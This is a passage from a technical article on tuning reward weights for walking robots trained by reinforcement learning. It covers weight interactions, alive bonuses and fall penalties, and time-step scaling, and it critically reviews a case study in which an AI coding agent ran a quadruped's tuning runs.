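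A tuner can measure velocity error and falls directly, so Morgenstein goes too far in claiming that nobody can judge a policy without this curve. A small spread also doesn't mean the robot does the right thing. NVIDIA warns that too little exploration can leave the policy stuck on a poor solution early. It recommends comparing the reward with a task metric, because a rising reward with a flat metric means the robot is exploiting the reward. Miller relies most on a breakdown of the return by term, which can show, for instance, a robot collecting an energy bonus while ignoring the task.

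### From fault to weight

Most of the practical advice links a fault in the video to a change in the reward. The table below combines advice from several guides, including two not yet mentioned. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025) explains the purpose of each gait term in its humanoid rewards, and osrbot's *Design Notes* record how the developers of a walking-robot project fixed particular faults. The guides rarely mention side effects, so entries marked "inferred" are based on what the term rewards, not on anyone's report.

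| Seen in the video | Likely cause | Usual change | Possible side effect | Advice from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet drag or shuffle | A sliding foot can meet the speed command | Raise air-time or foot-clearance weight; penalise sliding | High steps and more torque (inferred) | *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding*, Menlo, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz |
| Many small stutter steps | Falling costs more than anything else | Lower the fall penalty (inferred) | More falls early in training (inferred) | Morgenstein, for the cause |
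| Body crouches | No term sets the body's height (inferred) | Raise the penalty on height error | Less freedom to bend on rough ground (inferred) | *Parameter Tuning Guide*, for the term |
| Joints jitter | Abrupt commands cost too little | Raise the action-rate penalty gradually | Robot stops exploring and learns the task badly | NVIDIA, Miller |
| Robot stands still | Moving costs more than tracking earns (inferred), or too little exploration | Penalise standing under a move command; raise the entropy bonus | Noisier training (inferred) | osrbot, *Parameter Tuning Guide* |
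| Robot circles while seeming to go forward | Forward speed counts only relative to the robot's own heading | Penalise turning and sideways motion | Slow response to turn commands (inferred) | osrbot |
| Robot limps | One leg can do most of the work | Raise left-right alternation; penalise asymmetry | Less adaptable steps on uneven ground (inferred) | osrbot |
| Feet hit the ground hard | Impact costs nothing | Penalise contact force | Lower steps (inferred) | Menlo, Dowdy and Chagas Vaz |

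Few of these remedies are reported with a test. osrbot's developers made four changes to fix the limp and a weak leg lift: they raised the alternation weight, added a symmetry penalty, raised the air-time weight and increased the size of the leg swings built into the controller. They don't say in their notes which of these helped. A change seen after one run may also be luck, so NVIDIA advises testing final settings on at least five random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run.

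Jitter may come from a small action-rate penalty, a short training run, a stiff joint controller or too many sharp tracking terms, and these causes look alike on video. The size of the correction matters too. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* found that stability penalties improved velocity tracking up to a weight of −10 but were harmful at −12. If a guide only says which weight to raise, the tuner still has to find out how far to raise it.

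### Where the accounts disagree

Walking rewards normally include penalties on how the robot moves, and NVIDIA calls the action-rate penalty the most important one for getting a policy to work on hardware. Miller avoids penalties where possible. She has tried to get smooth motion by limiting joint speed in the simulator, taking a running average of the policy's outputs, and adding penalties, with mixed results from all three. In her experience, limits and penalties can easily stop the robot from exploring, and averaging makes the task harder to learn because each movement depends partly on earlier outputs.

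Differences between the robots probably explain some of this. A hand that can't find the ball gains nothing from moving gently, so a smoothness penalty can stop it before it learns anything. A walking robot earns tracking reward as soon as it starts to move in the right direction, and violent motion can damage its motors. Phasing the penalties in late, as NVIDIA suggests, addresses the objection about exploration but not Miller's other complaint, that a reward with 15 task terms is unlikely to work for anyone else or on another task.

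Projects also differ in how much of the gait they prescribe. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz give their largest positive weight, 10, to a term that rewards a set pattern of foot contacts, and *Parameter Tuning Guide* lists a term for alternating steps with a period of 0.8 seconds. Menlo gives Asimov no gait clock, so that training can find a gait that suits the robot's limited ankles. In each case, the developers were happy with the resulting reward.

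Practitioners' most serious doubt is about how much reward tuning matters. Menlo reports that reward design "was not the main bottleneck" for Asimov and that reward changes alone never got the walking policy to work on the robot. The policy began to work when the team brought the simulated motors, timing and sensor inputs closer to the hardware. When the robot and the simulation disagree, NVIDIA advises correcting the simulation rather than compensating with rewards. Morgenstein ends by advising readers to measure the robot carefully. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, who otherwise stress their reward, report significant trouble on hardware until they added a neural network that imitates the Go1's real motors.

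These reports concern the step from simulation to the physical robot, where an inaccurate model can ruin a good gait. They don't contradict the view that the weights determine how the robot moves in simulation. If a gait is smooth in simulation and jittery on the robot, the simulation may be at fault, but so may the policy. NVIDIA warns that excessive simulated friction or damping can hide a policy's aggressive commands. The team inspects the commands sent to each joint before it trusts the video.

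Miller struggled with a basic task for weeks, then ran an automatic search over the learning algorithm's own settings and found that they had been the problem. She had put off the search because it felt like more effort than tinkering with the reward. This is one person's experience on one task, but it suggests why tuners might overrate the weights. The weights are easy to edit and every edit has a visible result, so people may keep adjusting them after something else has become the cause.

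### What tuners learn to notice

Some faults in these accounts would be easy to miss, so part of the skill is knowing which commands to test and where to look. A joint that touches its limit for one time step does so for only a fiftieth of a second. In a short clip, a robot that is circling can look like it is walking forward. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's robot scraped its calves only when it walked backwards, so a tuner who watched only forward walking would have missed it.

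Tuning also involves recognising a bad gait before being able to say what is wrong with it. Morgenstein describes the stuttering humanoid's gait as "not quite confident", and NVIDIA's cue for adding a style term is that the behaviour looks ugly. Someone who has watched hundreds of rollouts may apply those words consistently, but a beginner can't turn them into a threshold.

Rules about particular weights are easier to write down but transfer poorly between projects, because the right number depends on the robot and the rest of the reward. "Raise the air-time weight to 0.5" may be good advice in one project and useless in another. Morgenstein says that finding the right terms and weights takes practice on the particular robot. The Stanford handout warns students that small changes can have unexpected effects and refers them to the teaching assistants for help. Much of this knowledge seems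 to pass from person to person.

Miller spent nine months learning the tools and another nine on her first project. She logged nearly 7,000 trial-and-error runs, though many probably changed something other than a reward weight. Her first task took months to get working, and she says she can now iterate on a new one in a day. Some of that speedup surely comes from experience, but she also has working code to start from, and her account doesn't show how much each contributed.

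A tuner who copies a list of reward weights that worked on another robot avoids the many combinations that never produce walking. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* found that one list can work for a large range of robots. But the tuner doesn't learn what failed, because the list leaves out failed attempts. Without Dowdy and Chagas Vaz's explanation, a reader who saw −100 beside the joint limit couldn't tell whether a smaller number had failed or nobody had tried one.

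Checking whether a reward term can be removed takes at least one training run, and keeping it has no obvious downside, so old terms tend to stay. The next project may then inherit a penalty for a fault that its own robot never had. To preserve the history behind reward terms, *reward-penalty-engineering*, a guide for a quadruped navigation project, has the tuner state a hypothesis for each change, test it and archive the result.

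## Why changing one weight changes the effect of others

A weight that works in one reward function can fail in another because training optimizes only the total reward. The same torque penalty can make one robot walk more gently and make another stop walking, depending on how much reward the robot gets for walking, how much it would get for standing still or falling, and how much the other penalties already subtract.

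Comparing the returns of a few simple behaviours shows many of these effects. The comparison shows which behaviour a reward favours, but training doesn't always find the behaviour with the highest return.

### Scaling the weights and shifting the total

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every policy's return by that number, so the best policy doesn't change. For example, a tracking weight of 1 and a penalty weight of −0.1 set the same trade-off as weights of 10 and −1. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a designer can fix one weight and tune the others relative to it.

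Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best if all episodes have the same length, because every policy's return changes by the same amount. If a fall ends the episode, a policy that stays up longer receives the constant more often, so the best policy may change. Most other added terms can also change the best policy, but those built with a method called potential-based shaping do not.

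The overall scale of the reward can affect learning. If the rewards are 50 times larger, the critic's prediction errors are about 50 times larger, and the squared errors it is trained to minimise are about 2,500 times larger. PPO programs often cap the size of each update, and if one cap covers both the policy and the critic, a very large critic error can leave only a small update for the policy.

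Some programs avoid this by rescaling rewards automatically. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which studies training with a recovery controller that sometimes takes over from the policy, uses this rescaling for some of the algorithms it tests.

### When standing still earns more than walking

Suppose the tracking term has a weight of 1 and uses the same formula as the A1, *e*^(−error²/0.25). At a command of 1 m/s, a motionless robot earns about 0.02 a step from this term, and a robot walking at exactly the right speed earns 1. Walking brings larger penalties than standing, because the joints work harder and the body shakes more, but it still earns more overall if the extra penalties stay below 0.98 a step.

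At a command of 0.3 m/s, the motionless robot is only 0.3 m/s off and earns 0.70. Walking now earns more only if its extra penalties stay below 0.30. If walking costs 0.4 a step more than standing, the same weights favour walking at 1 m/s and standing at 0.3 m/s. In general, walking at a commanded speed *v* earns more when

$$C < w\left(1 - e^{-v^2/s}\right)$$

where $C$ is the extra penalty for walking, $w$ is the tracking weight and $s$ is the number that divides the squared error. With $C = 0.4$, $w = 1$ and $s = 0.25$, the switch comes at about 0.36 m/s.

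The A1 weights listed earlier also favour standing at low speeds. The example trot earned about 2.0 a step. With no command to turn, a motionless A1 earns the full 0.75 for its yaw rate and up to 1.5 for velocity tracking, so standing earns more than that trot when the commanded speed is below about 0.2 m/s. The actual threshold is probably lower, because a standing robot also uses some torque and a slow trot is penalised less than a fast one.

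Designers can make standing still less attractive by dividing the squared velocity error by a smaller number. *FT-WBC* (2026), which trains a legged robot with an arm to cope with faults, gives this divisor as σ² with σ = 0.25, or 0.0625. Sabatini and colleagues use σ = 0.5, which makes the divisor 0.25. The table compares the two with a tracking weight of 1.

| Commanded speed | Standing earns (÷ 0.25) | Limit on walking's extra penalties | Standing earns (÷ 0.0625) | Limit on walking's extra penalties |
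|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The narrower curve makes high commanded speeds harder to learn. With a command of 1 m/s, an untrained robot that starts creeping forward at 0.1 m/s gains about 0.02 in reward per step under the wide curve, but only about 0.000002 under the narrow one, which is too little to learn from.

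Starting with slow commands, as Morgenstein's colleague did with Spot, can cause the opposite problem. *Parameter Tuning Guide* starts the G1 with commands of at most 0.1 m/s. If its tracking term divides the squared velocity error by 0.25, a motionless robot earns at least 96% of the tracking reward. The incentive to move would then have to come from other terms, such as +0.5 for alternating steps and +1.0 for foot clearance.

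A tuner could instead raise the tracking weight from 1 to 2, which raises the limit at 0.3 m/s from 0.30 to 0.60. But every penalty then counts half as much relative to tracking. A torque penalty that had kept the gait gentle may become too weak, even though its own weight hasn't changed.

Some designers change the structure of the reward instead. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that with exponential tracking alone, its robot never crossed hard obstacles. It adds a bonus for keeping forward speed within a set band around the command. A robot that stops outside the band loses the whole bonus, so stopping lowers its reward by more than it would with tracking alone.

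*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) replaces velocity tracking with a reward for being at a target location at the end of the episode. The robot can then choose a gentle way to get there, as long as it arrives in time. But this creates a new interaction between the penalties and the discount factor. The final reward comes at the same time whether the robot sets off early or late, while discounting makes later penalties count for less, so the robot does better by waiting and then hurrying. The paper therefore also penalises stalling.

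### When falling earns more than staying up

Morgenstein's rule of keeping the total reward positive follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a robot loses 0.1 a step on balance and the discount factor is 0.99. The return from staying up indefinitely is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} 0.99^t \times (-0.1) = \frac{-0.1}{1-0.99} = -10$$

A robot that falls immediately gets 0. In practice a fall takes time, but a robot that hits the ground after half a second loses only 2.2, which is much better than losing 10.

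Net losses of this size are plausible early in training. An untrained policy's outputs are random, with a standard deviation of about 1. The squared difference between two such outputs averages about 2, so the A1's twelve outputs give an action-rate value of about 24 and a penalty of about 0.24 a step. If the command is to walk at 1 m/s and turn at 1 rad/s, a robot that barely moves earns about 0.04 a step for tracking, which leaves a net loss of about 0.2 before any penalty for torque or joint acceleration.

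*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) demonstrates this by plotting how the total cost of keeping a motor-driven simulated pendulum upright changes with the controller's settings. When episodes ended once the pendulum tipped more than 2 radians from upright, the plots showed a false optimum where the controller tipped the pendulum over to avoid further costs. Adding an alive bonus removed this optimum. The paper warns that earlier papers say too little about the danger of combining early endings with negative rewards.

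Letting the episode continue after a fall would remove the incentive but slow learning. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to copy recorded movements, ends episodes when the torso or head touches the ground, because early training data would otherwise consist mostly of characters struggling on the floor.

### Alive bonuses, fall penalties and clipping

An alive bonus of 0.15 a step turns the loss of 0.1 into a gain of 0.05, so staying up is worth about +5. *HuMBLE* (2026), a project on learning to walk from human motion, also includes a constant survival term to keep the total positive. The table shows how the other common remedies change the example.

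| Remedy | Return from staying up | Return from falling at once | Behaviour the reward favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | 0 | Falling |
| Alive bonus of 0.15 a step | +5 | 0 | Staying up |
| One-off fall penalty of 15 | −10 | −15 | Staying up |
| Counting negative totals as 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The alive bonus and the fall penalty both put staying up ahead by 5, because they are nearly the same device. If a robot collects a bonus $b$ at each step until it falls at step $T$, the bonuses add up to

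$$\frac{b\,(1-\gamma^T)}{1-\gamma} = \frac{b}{1-\gamma} - \gamma^T\,\frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

The first part on the right is the same for every policy. The second part equals a penalty of $b/(1-\gamma)$ at the moment of the fall. For a bonus of 0.15 and a discount factor of 0.99, that penalty is 15. The two rewards therefore rank policies the same way. By the same conversion, the G1's fall weight of −200 in Sabatini and colleagues' list corresponds to an alive bonus of 2.0, about 13 times the one in *Parameter Tuning Guide*.

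Morgenstein therefore can't justify preferring the alive bonus to the fall penalty by the behaviour each favours, but the bonus may still be easier to tune. A tuner can check in the logs whether the average reward per step is positive, whereas a fall penalty has to exceed a hundred times the loss per step. The bonus also appears in the critic's training data at every step, while the penalty appears only when a robot falls.

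A survival bonus can also be too large. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, trained a simulated two-legged walker with survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5, ten times each, and tested every policy without the bonus. A bonus of 1 worked best by a wide margin. When trained without a bonus, the walker tended to fall forward, and with a bonus of 5 it balanced but never took a step.

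A simple model helps to explain why a bonus of 5 could stop a robot from walking. Suppose walking earns an extra $g$ a step but carries a chance $p$ of falling at each step, while standing is safe. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking has the higher return only if

$$p < \frac{g}{99\,b}$$

At 50 control steps a second, with $g = 1$ and a bonus of 1, walking earns more than standing if the robot falls less than about once every 2 seconds. With a bonus of 5, it has to fall less than about once every 10 seconds. A robot that falls every 5 seconds early in training therefore earns more by walking under the small bonus and by standing under the large one. If it never learns to walk well, it never receives the higher reward that walking would eventually earn.

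By default, LeggedGym-Ex counts a negative total reward as zero, so a robot has no reason to stay up until its total rises above zero. This clipping also favours uneven behaviour. A robot that alternates between +0.5 and −0.5 averages 0 without clipping and 0.25 with it, so clipping ranks it above a robot that earns a steady 0.2. A tuner who raises a penalty may see little change, because the total was already counted as zero whenever the penalty applied.

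*SafeExplorer* uses the same kind of floor for its Unitree Go1 and leaves an optional fall penalty at 0 in its main experiments. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) clips only the velocity error inside one penalty, which limits how much that penalty can subtract while the other terms keep their full effect.

A designer can also multiply terms instead of adding them. *RL + Model-based Control* (2023) multiplies a score for following a reference motion by scores for smooth commands, feet that don't slip and a level body. Each score is between 0 and 1, so the total can't be negative and the robot gains nothing by falling early.

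Multiplying the scores doesn't remove the incentive to stand still, however. If standing at a command of 0.3 m/s gives a tracking score of 0.70 and perfect scores for everything else, walking with perfect tracking has to keep the product of its other scores above 0.70 to earn more. This is the same 0.30 margin as in the weighted sum.

*CaT* (2024) uses the effect of ending episodes early to enforce limits, such as a maximum torque. When the robot breaks a limit, the simulation continues, but the learning algorithm treats the robot's future reward as cut off, with a probability that grows with the size of the violation.

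If breaking a limit can make the robot lose its future return, the strength of that penalty depends on every other weight in the reward. When the robot expects a future return of 5, a 10% chance of losing it is a penalty of about 0.5. If a tuner doubles all the task weights, the penalty rises to about 1.0. If the expected return is negative, the robot gains by breaking the limit.

### The time step as a hidden weight

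mjlab and similar frameworks multiply every weight by the time step, or 0.02 at 50 steps a second, which leaves the ratios the same. Trouble starts when a tuner copies a weight from a project that doesn't multiply, because the copied term becomes 50 times weaker relative to the others. An alive bonus of 0.15 would add 0.003 a step. To offset a loss of 0.1 a step, the listed bonus would have to exceed 5.

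Papers don't always state whether their reward weights include the time step as a factor. *Experience-Learning Inspired Two-Step Reward Method for Efficient Legged Locomotion Learning* (2024), which trains a six-legged robot, lists weights such as "1dt" for tracking velocity and "2dt" for vertical motion. Knox and colleagues recommend publishing the time step, the discount factor and the conditions for ending an episode along with the reward, since readers can't work out what the weights do without them.

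The scaling also doesn't fully remove the effect of changing the control rate. If a tuner moves from 50 to 200 steps a second, three things change:

- A penalty for a single event, such as a fall, shrinks to a quarter, because the event still happens once but the multiplier is four times smaller.
- The action-rate penalty falls to about a sixteenth for the same smooth motion. Each command changes a quarter as much from one step to the next, and the term squares the change.
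- The discount factor covers a shorter time. At 0.99, a reward counts for less than 10% after about 230 steps, which is 4.6 seconds at the slower rate and 1.1 seconds at the faster one.

The blog post *time discretization* suggests choosing the discount factor from a time horizon in seconds. A tuner who uses 0.99 at 50 steps a second would have to raise it to about 0.9975 at 200 steps a second to look equally far ahead.

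mjlab lets users turn the scaling off for algorithms that expect unscaled rewards. Turning it off multiplies the whole reward by 50, which leaves the best policy unchanged but can affect learning in the ways described earlier.

### How one motion links the terms

A robot's leg length alone links several reward terms. Suppose a small quadruped trots at 1 m/s and each foot spends as long on the ground as in the air. The body moves 0.3 metres over a foot that stays on the ground for 0.3 seconds, and 0.5 metres if the foot stays down for 0.5 seconds.

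Suppose also that the hips are 0.3 metres above the ground and a fully stretched leg is 0.4 metres long. A leg must extend to 0.34 metres at the extremes of the short step and 0.39 metres at those of the long step. At 0.39 metres the leg is almost straight, which leaves little room to correct a stumble.

Raising the air-time weight to get longer steps forces the robot to change something else. It could crouch, which loses reward if there is a term for body height. It could push off and glide between steps, but staying airborne for 0.1 seconds takes an upward speed of about 0.5 m/s, and the A1's weight of −2.0 on vertical speed makes that a penalty of nearly 0.5 at take-off. It could also walk more slowly and lose tracking reward. The new fault depends on which of the other weights is smallest, so the same change can produce a crouch in one project and a slow robot in another.

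Some parts of a robot's motion don't affect the task, so penalizing them doesn't interfere with it. For example, an arm with more joints than it needs can move its elbow while its hand stays still. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* points out that a reward based only on the hand's position and orientation is the same for all of these elbow movements. A velocity penalty damps them without pulling the hand away from its target.

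This freedom is also why Morgenstein advises tuning terms that the robot can satisfy separately, such as foot height and walking speed. The advice works only while the robot has that freedom. Raising the feet from 10 to 15 centimetres may have little effect on a slow walk, but at high speed the legs have to swing faster to reach that height in time.

### Terms that measure nearly the same thing

Walking rewards often contain several penalties on effort and abrupt movement. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) has separate penalties for motor power, squared torque, changes in the policy's outputs, joint speed, joint acceleration and exceeding a speed limit.

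Some of these terms rise and fall together. If a joint swings back and forth with amplitude $A$ and frequency $f$, its average squared speed is proportional to $A^2f^2$ and its average squared acceleration to $A^2f^4$. At a fixed frequency, making the swing 10% smaller reduces both by 19%. Penalties on the two then act like one larger penalty. If three such penalties are equal and a tuner raises the weight of one by 50%, the combined penalty rises by only 17%. The tuner may conclude that the term does nothing, although the three together may be restricting the robot's movement.

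The speed and acceleration penalties differ for fast, small movements. Suppose a leg joint swings by 0.3 radians twice a second and also trembles by 0.01 radians ten times a second. The tremor adds about 3% to the average squared speed but about 69% to the average squared acceleration. An acceleration penalty is therefore much better at reducing a tremor, but in a smooth gait it mostly duplicates the speed penalty.

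Knox and colleagues' eight checks for reward functions include one for redundant terms, and they recommend removing the overlap. That isn't always possible for a walking robot, because two terms may overlap in an ordinary stride but differ when the robot trembles. A tuner can still look at their combined penalty before deciding that either one is too small.

Terms with similar names can also be computed differently. The stair-climbing paper prints its power penalty as the sum of torque times joint speed. That product is negative when a motor brakes, so the formula as printed rewards braking. mjlab's power term counts only positive power, so a weight copied from one to the other would have a different effect.

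### The number of combinations

In a reward with 20 terms, any of the 190 pairs of terms might interact. *Parameter Tuning Guide* lists 19 weights for the G1, which makes 171 pairs. Trying every combination of three values for each of 20 weights would take 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, training runs. At 20 minutes per run on one machine, that would take about 130,000 years.

| Search over 20 weights, three values each | Training runs | Machine time at 20 minutes a run |
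|---|---|---|
| Change one weight at a time | 41 | 14 hours |
| Also change every pair together | 801 | 11 days |
| Try every combination | 3.5 billion | 130,000 years |

Changing one weight at a time takes one run for the starting point and two for each weight. Each pair of weights adds four combinations in which both differ from the starting point.

The total makes tuning look harder than it is, because a tuner needs only a good enough policy. If 5% of the settings in the chosen range are good enough, 60 random settings have a 95% chance of including at least one, regardless of how many weights there are. Trying 60 settings takes 20 hours. This estimate depends on the 5%, which nobody knows in advance, and on having a task metric that can identify the good policies. The wide ranges of workable weights in the simulated arm study also suggest that some interactions are too weak to matter.

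### When changing one weight at a time misleads

Changing one weight at a time makes it easier to tell what caused a difference, but the result only holds for the values the other weights had at the time. It is most misleading when the robot is close to switching from one behaviour to another.

The robot with a command of 0.3 m/s walks only if its extra penalties stay below 0.30. Suppose a torque penalty and a penalty on jerky commands each subtract 0.2 from the reward when the robot walks. A tuner who tries each penalty alone sees the robot walk and concludes that both are harmless. With both switched on, the penalties for walking total 0.4 and the robot stands still.

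The opposite mistake is also possible. If the torque and jerkiness penalties each subtract 0.35 from the reward for walking, the robot stands still, and removing just one doesn't help because the remaining penalty is still too large. The tuner sees no improvement from either change and may conclude that neither penalty is the cause. The robot walks only if the tuner removes both penalties or raises the tracking weight.

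Some improvements also need two changes at once. To get longer steps, a tuner might need to raise the air-time weight and lower the penalty on vertical motion. Raising the air-time weight alone might make the robot crouch, and lowering the vertical penalty alone might make it bounce. A tuner who rejects each change after a single run won't find the combination.

Published comparisons can have the same weakness. Reda and colleagues generally varied one design choice at a time in standard simulated environments. The survival bonus of 1 that worked best was also the environment's default, so the other reward terms had probably been tuned around it. Reda and colleagues make a similar point about their comparison of controlling the joints by direct torques and by target angles. The benchmark's rewards and starting positions suited torque control, which may have put target angles at a disadvantage.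 The robot with target angles easily learned to hold one pose and collect the survival bonus, so they had to train it first from more varied starting positions.

Changing one weight at a time is safer when the robot is far from switching to a different behaviour, the change is small and the term overlaps little with others. A tuner can check the first condition by hand, by calculating the return for a robot that stands still at the slowest command and for one that falls in the first second. If either is close to the return of the current gait, a small change to any penalty could change the behaviour completely.

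Because a weight's effect depends on the other weights, a rejected value may be worth retrying after a large change elsewhere in the reward. In one logged tuning campaign, penalty weights that failed early on worked later. A note that reads only "−0.05 on jerky commands: robot stands still" omits the conditions that produced this result, including the tracking weight, the command range and the other penalties.

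## A tuning campaign recorded run by run

*Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, a March 2026 case study by Nimesh Khandelwal and Shakti Gupta of the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, describes 73 numbered training runs on one quadruped, grouped into 14 rounds called waves. It includes many of the failed runs that papers usually leave out. The study shows how a tuning loop unfolds, but because an AI agent chose nearly all the changes, it is not evidence of how people tune or what they notice on video.

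### What the agent did

The robot, DHAV1, has twelve motorised joints and had to follow velocity commands over rough ground in the Isaac Lab simulator. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, did the tuning through OpenCode, a coding program that let it read and edit files, run commands and supervise background jobs. A human gave brief directions, such as to tune two training methods or consult published code for rough terrain. Claude chose the reward weights, started runs on four graphics cards, read the logs, stopped runs that had stalled and decided what to try next.

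The agent worked from the total reward, each term's contribution, the velocity error, the share of episodes that lasted to the time limit, and the terrain level, which rises as robots move on to harder ground. Khandelwal and Gupta describe no step in which the agent or a person watched a rollout. Most of the practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed judged their rewards by watching, so this campaign leaves out a large part of ordinary tuning.

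### Frozen simulations

In the first wave, total reward reached only about 7 to 10. Penalties on posture and abrupt motion cancelled the tracking reward almost from the start of training. The agent reduced these penalties, for example by cutting the weight on body tilt from −5.0 to −1.0. The robots then explored more, but many runs still stopped partway through.

Those stops happened because PhysX, the physics engine that Isaac Lab uses, would freeze and never recover. One run with softened penalties reached a total of 21.0 and froze after about 154 iterations. In waves three to five, the agent tried stronger tracking weights, different starting positions, other memory settings and fewer simulated robots. Using fewer robots delayed the freezes but didn't prevent them.

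In the sixth wave the agent changed the terrain. Runs on terrain with boxes and stair-like shapes froze repeatedly, whereas a run on a mixture of random bumps and smooth slopes finished all 500 iterations. No change to the reward weights could have fixed the freezes. Before it found the link to terrain, the agent could easily have mistaken a frozen run for evidence against whatever weight it had just changed.

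Khandelwal and Gupta call the boxes and stairs the practical root cause. But they report that only 30% to 50% of runs finished in the period after the switch, and that the eleventh wave was the first in which every run finished. The difficult terrain probably made freezes more common, but it can't have been the only cause.

The two training methods were plain PPO and HIM, a method from another quadruped project. On the same terrain with the same reward weights, plain PPO reached a total reward above 60 and a velocity error below 0.3 m/s, while HIM stayed below 10 with an error above 1.4 m/s. Robots trained with either method usually survived to the end of the episode, but the HIM robots did so by standing still, so the two methods would have looked about equal on survival alone. The agent moved most of its effort to plain PPO. The result is weak evidence about HIM in general because it comes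 from one adaptation in one project.

### Borrowed terms and a collapse

In the seventh wave, the agent read training code published by the robot maker Deep Robotics and copied four reward terms missing from its own reward. One rewards a gait in which diagonal pairs of legs move together. Two others penalise uneven air time and differences between joints that should mirror each other. The last concerns foot contact when the robot has no command to move.

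The agent's first settings were too harsh. Run 33 had weights of −10 on errors in body height, −10 on tilt and −0.1 on contact force. Its total reward was −0.85, and every episode ended with the robot's body on the ground.

The agent then reduced the penalties. Run 35 reached a total of 65.6 after 1,363 iterations. Run 39, which used stronger weights on gait and tracking, had a velocity error of 0.29 after 991 iterations, and 97% of its episodes lasted to the time limit.

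From the ninth wave on, the agent mostly changed one weight at a time and then combined the changes that seemed to help. The table shows the main runs. "Tracking" gives the weights on horizontal velocity and yaw rate.

| Run | Wave | Weights or change | Total reward | Velocity error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 7 | Height −10, tilt −10, contact force −0.1 | −0.85 | not given |
| 39 | 8 | Tracking 5/2.5, moderate penalties | 116.3 | 0.29 |
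| 43 | 9 | Tracking 7/3.5, gait 1.0 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| 52 | 10 | Gait lowered to 0.5 | 156.3 | 0.271 |
| 53 | 10 | Height penalty raised to −10 | 161.9 | 0.275 |
| 58 | 11 | Gait 0.5, height −10, tilt −10 | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| 63 | 12 | As run 58, uneven air time −6 instead of −4 | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 66 | 13 | As run 63, tracking 8/4 | 174.1 | 0.282 |
| 71 | 14 | As run 63, gait 0.25 | 151.1 | 0.272 |

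Run 63 had the lowest velocity error, and no run in the last two waves beat it. The agent had found that the robot tracked commands slightly better with a weaker gait reward and stronger posture penalties, a combination that isn't obvious beforehand.

Khandelwal and Gupta describe the steps from run 39 to run 63 as genuine improvements, each confirmed by changing a single variable. In the table, only the step from run 58 to run 63 changed a single weight and reduced the error, by 0.003 m/s. Run 43 had stronger tracking weights than run 39 but also trained for twice as long. Run 52's error of 0.271 is not clearly better than run 43's 0.27, which was rounded from a value between 0.265 and 0.275. The agent carried forward run 53's stronger height penalty as a success, but that run's error was at the top of this range. Run 58 changed the height and tilt weights together.

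### A higher total with worse tracking

Among the seven runs from waves 9 to 14 in the table, run 66 has the highest total reward and the largest velocity error. A tuner who chose by total reward would have picked the run that followed commands least accurately.

The higher tracking weights alone could account for the rise in total reward from 153.4 in run 63 to 174.1 in run 66. In run 63's logs, the two tracking terms contributed roughly 6 and 2.7, which are averages per second over a 20-second episode if Isaac Lab's usual settings applied. Raising their weights from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4 multiplies both contributions by 8/7, even if the robot moves exactly as before. That adds about 1.2 per second, or 25 over an episode, which would have brought run 63's total to about 178, slightly more than run 66 reached.

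The correction is to divide each term's logged contribution $\bar r_i$ by its weight:

$$\bar f_i = \frac{\bar r_i}{w_i}$$

Dividing a logged reward term by its weight gives the term's average value before weighting. For run 63, this is about 6/7 = 0.86 for horizontal velocity and 2.7/3.5 = 0.77 for yaw rate. According to Khandelwal and Gupta, a run with weights of 5 for horizontal velocity and 2.5 for yaw rate and a run with weights of 7 and 3.5 both had a normalised tracking score of about 0.88. Their total rewards were about 116 and 155, and the 39-point difference came mostly from the larger weights.

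Dividing a reward term by its weight makes runs comparable only if the term's formula stays the same. For example, a narrower tracking curve would lower the score of an identical motion. Combining the normalised terms into a new total also requires choosing weights again, so they can't be used to decide whether slightly better tracking is worth a rougher gait.

The same caution applies to the paper's headline comparison. Khandelwal and Gupta report that total reward rose about sixteenfold, from around 7 in the first wave to 116.3 in run 39. The training method, terrain, reward terms and weights all changed in between, so the ratio doesn't measure how much better the robot walked. The velocity errors are more informative. The best error fell from 0.38 in the third wave to 0.29 in the eighth and 0.263 in the twelfth.

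Jahany (2026), in *Training a Custom Quadruped from Scratch in Isaac Lab*, calls the total reward "meaningless across reward configs". Velocity error can mislead too, if the robots often fall. In Jahany's training log for a quadruped called ZHAW Wild, the velocity error was 0.03 at the start, when episodes lasted 14 steps, and 0.54 after 1,500 iterations, when the robot could walk for several seconds.

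The logged tracking error was probably low while the robot was collapsing because Isaac Lab adds up the error at each step and divides by a fixed number of steps. An episode that ends early would then add little error, even if the robot tracks commands badly. For example, an error of 1 m/s for 14 steps, divided by 500, would be logged as 0.03. The distortion should be small in DHAV1's best runs, because about 97% of their episodes ran to the end. It could matter in the early waves, so a tuner should read the error alongside the episode length.

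### The same penalties in a dead run and a good one

Run 33, which collapsed, and run 58, the best run up to that point, both used weights of −10 on height and −10 on tilt. Khandelwal and Gupta call this setting "aggressive" when discussing the collapse, but later credit the stability of the eleventh wave, which included run 58, partly to "moderate penalties".

The likely explanation is that the penalties were weighed against a larger reward in run 58. The agent had raised the tracking weights in the eighth wave, after run 33, and run 58 used weights of 7 and 3.5. Run 33's robots had less to gain from walking, so they may have been losing reward at every step, which favours an early fall. All of that run's episodes ended in a fall.

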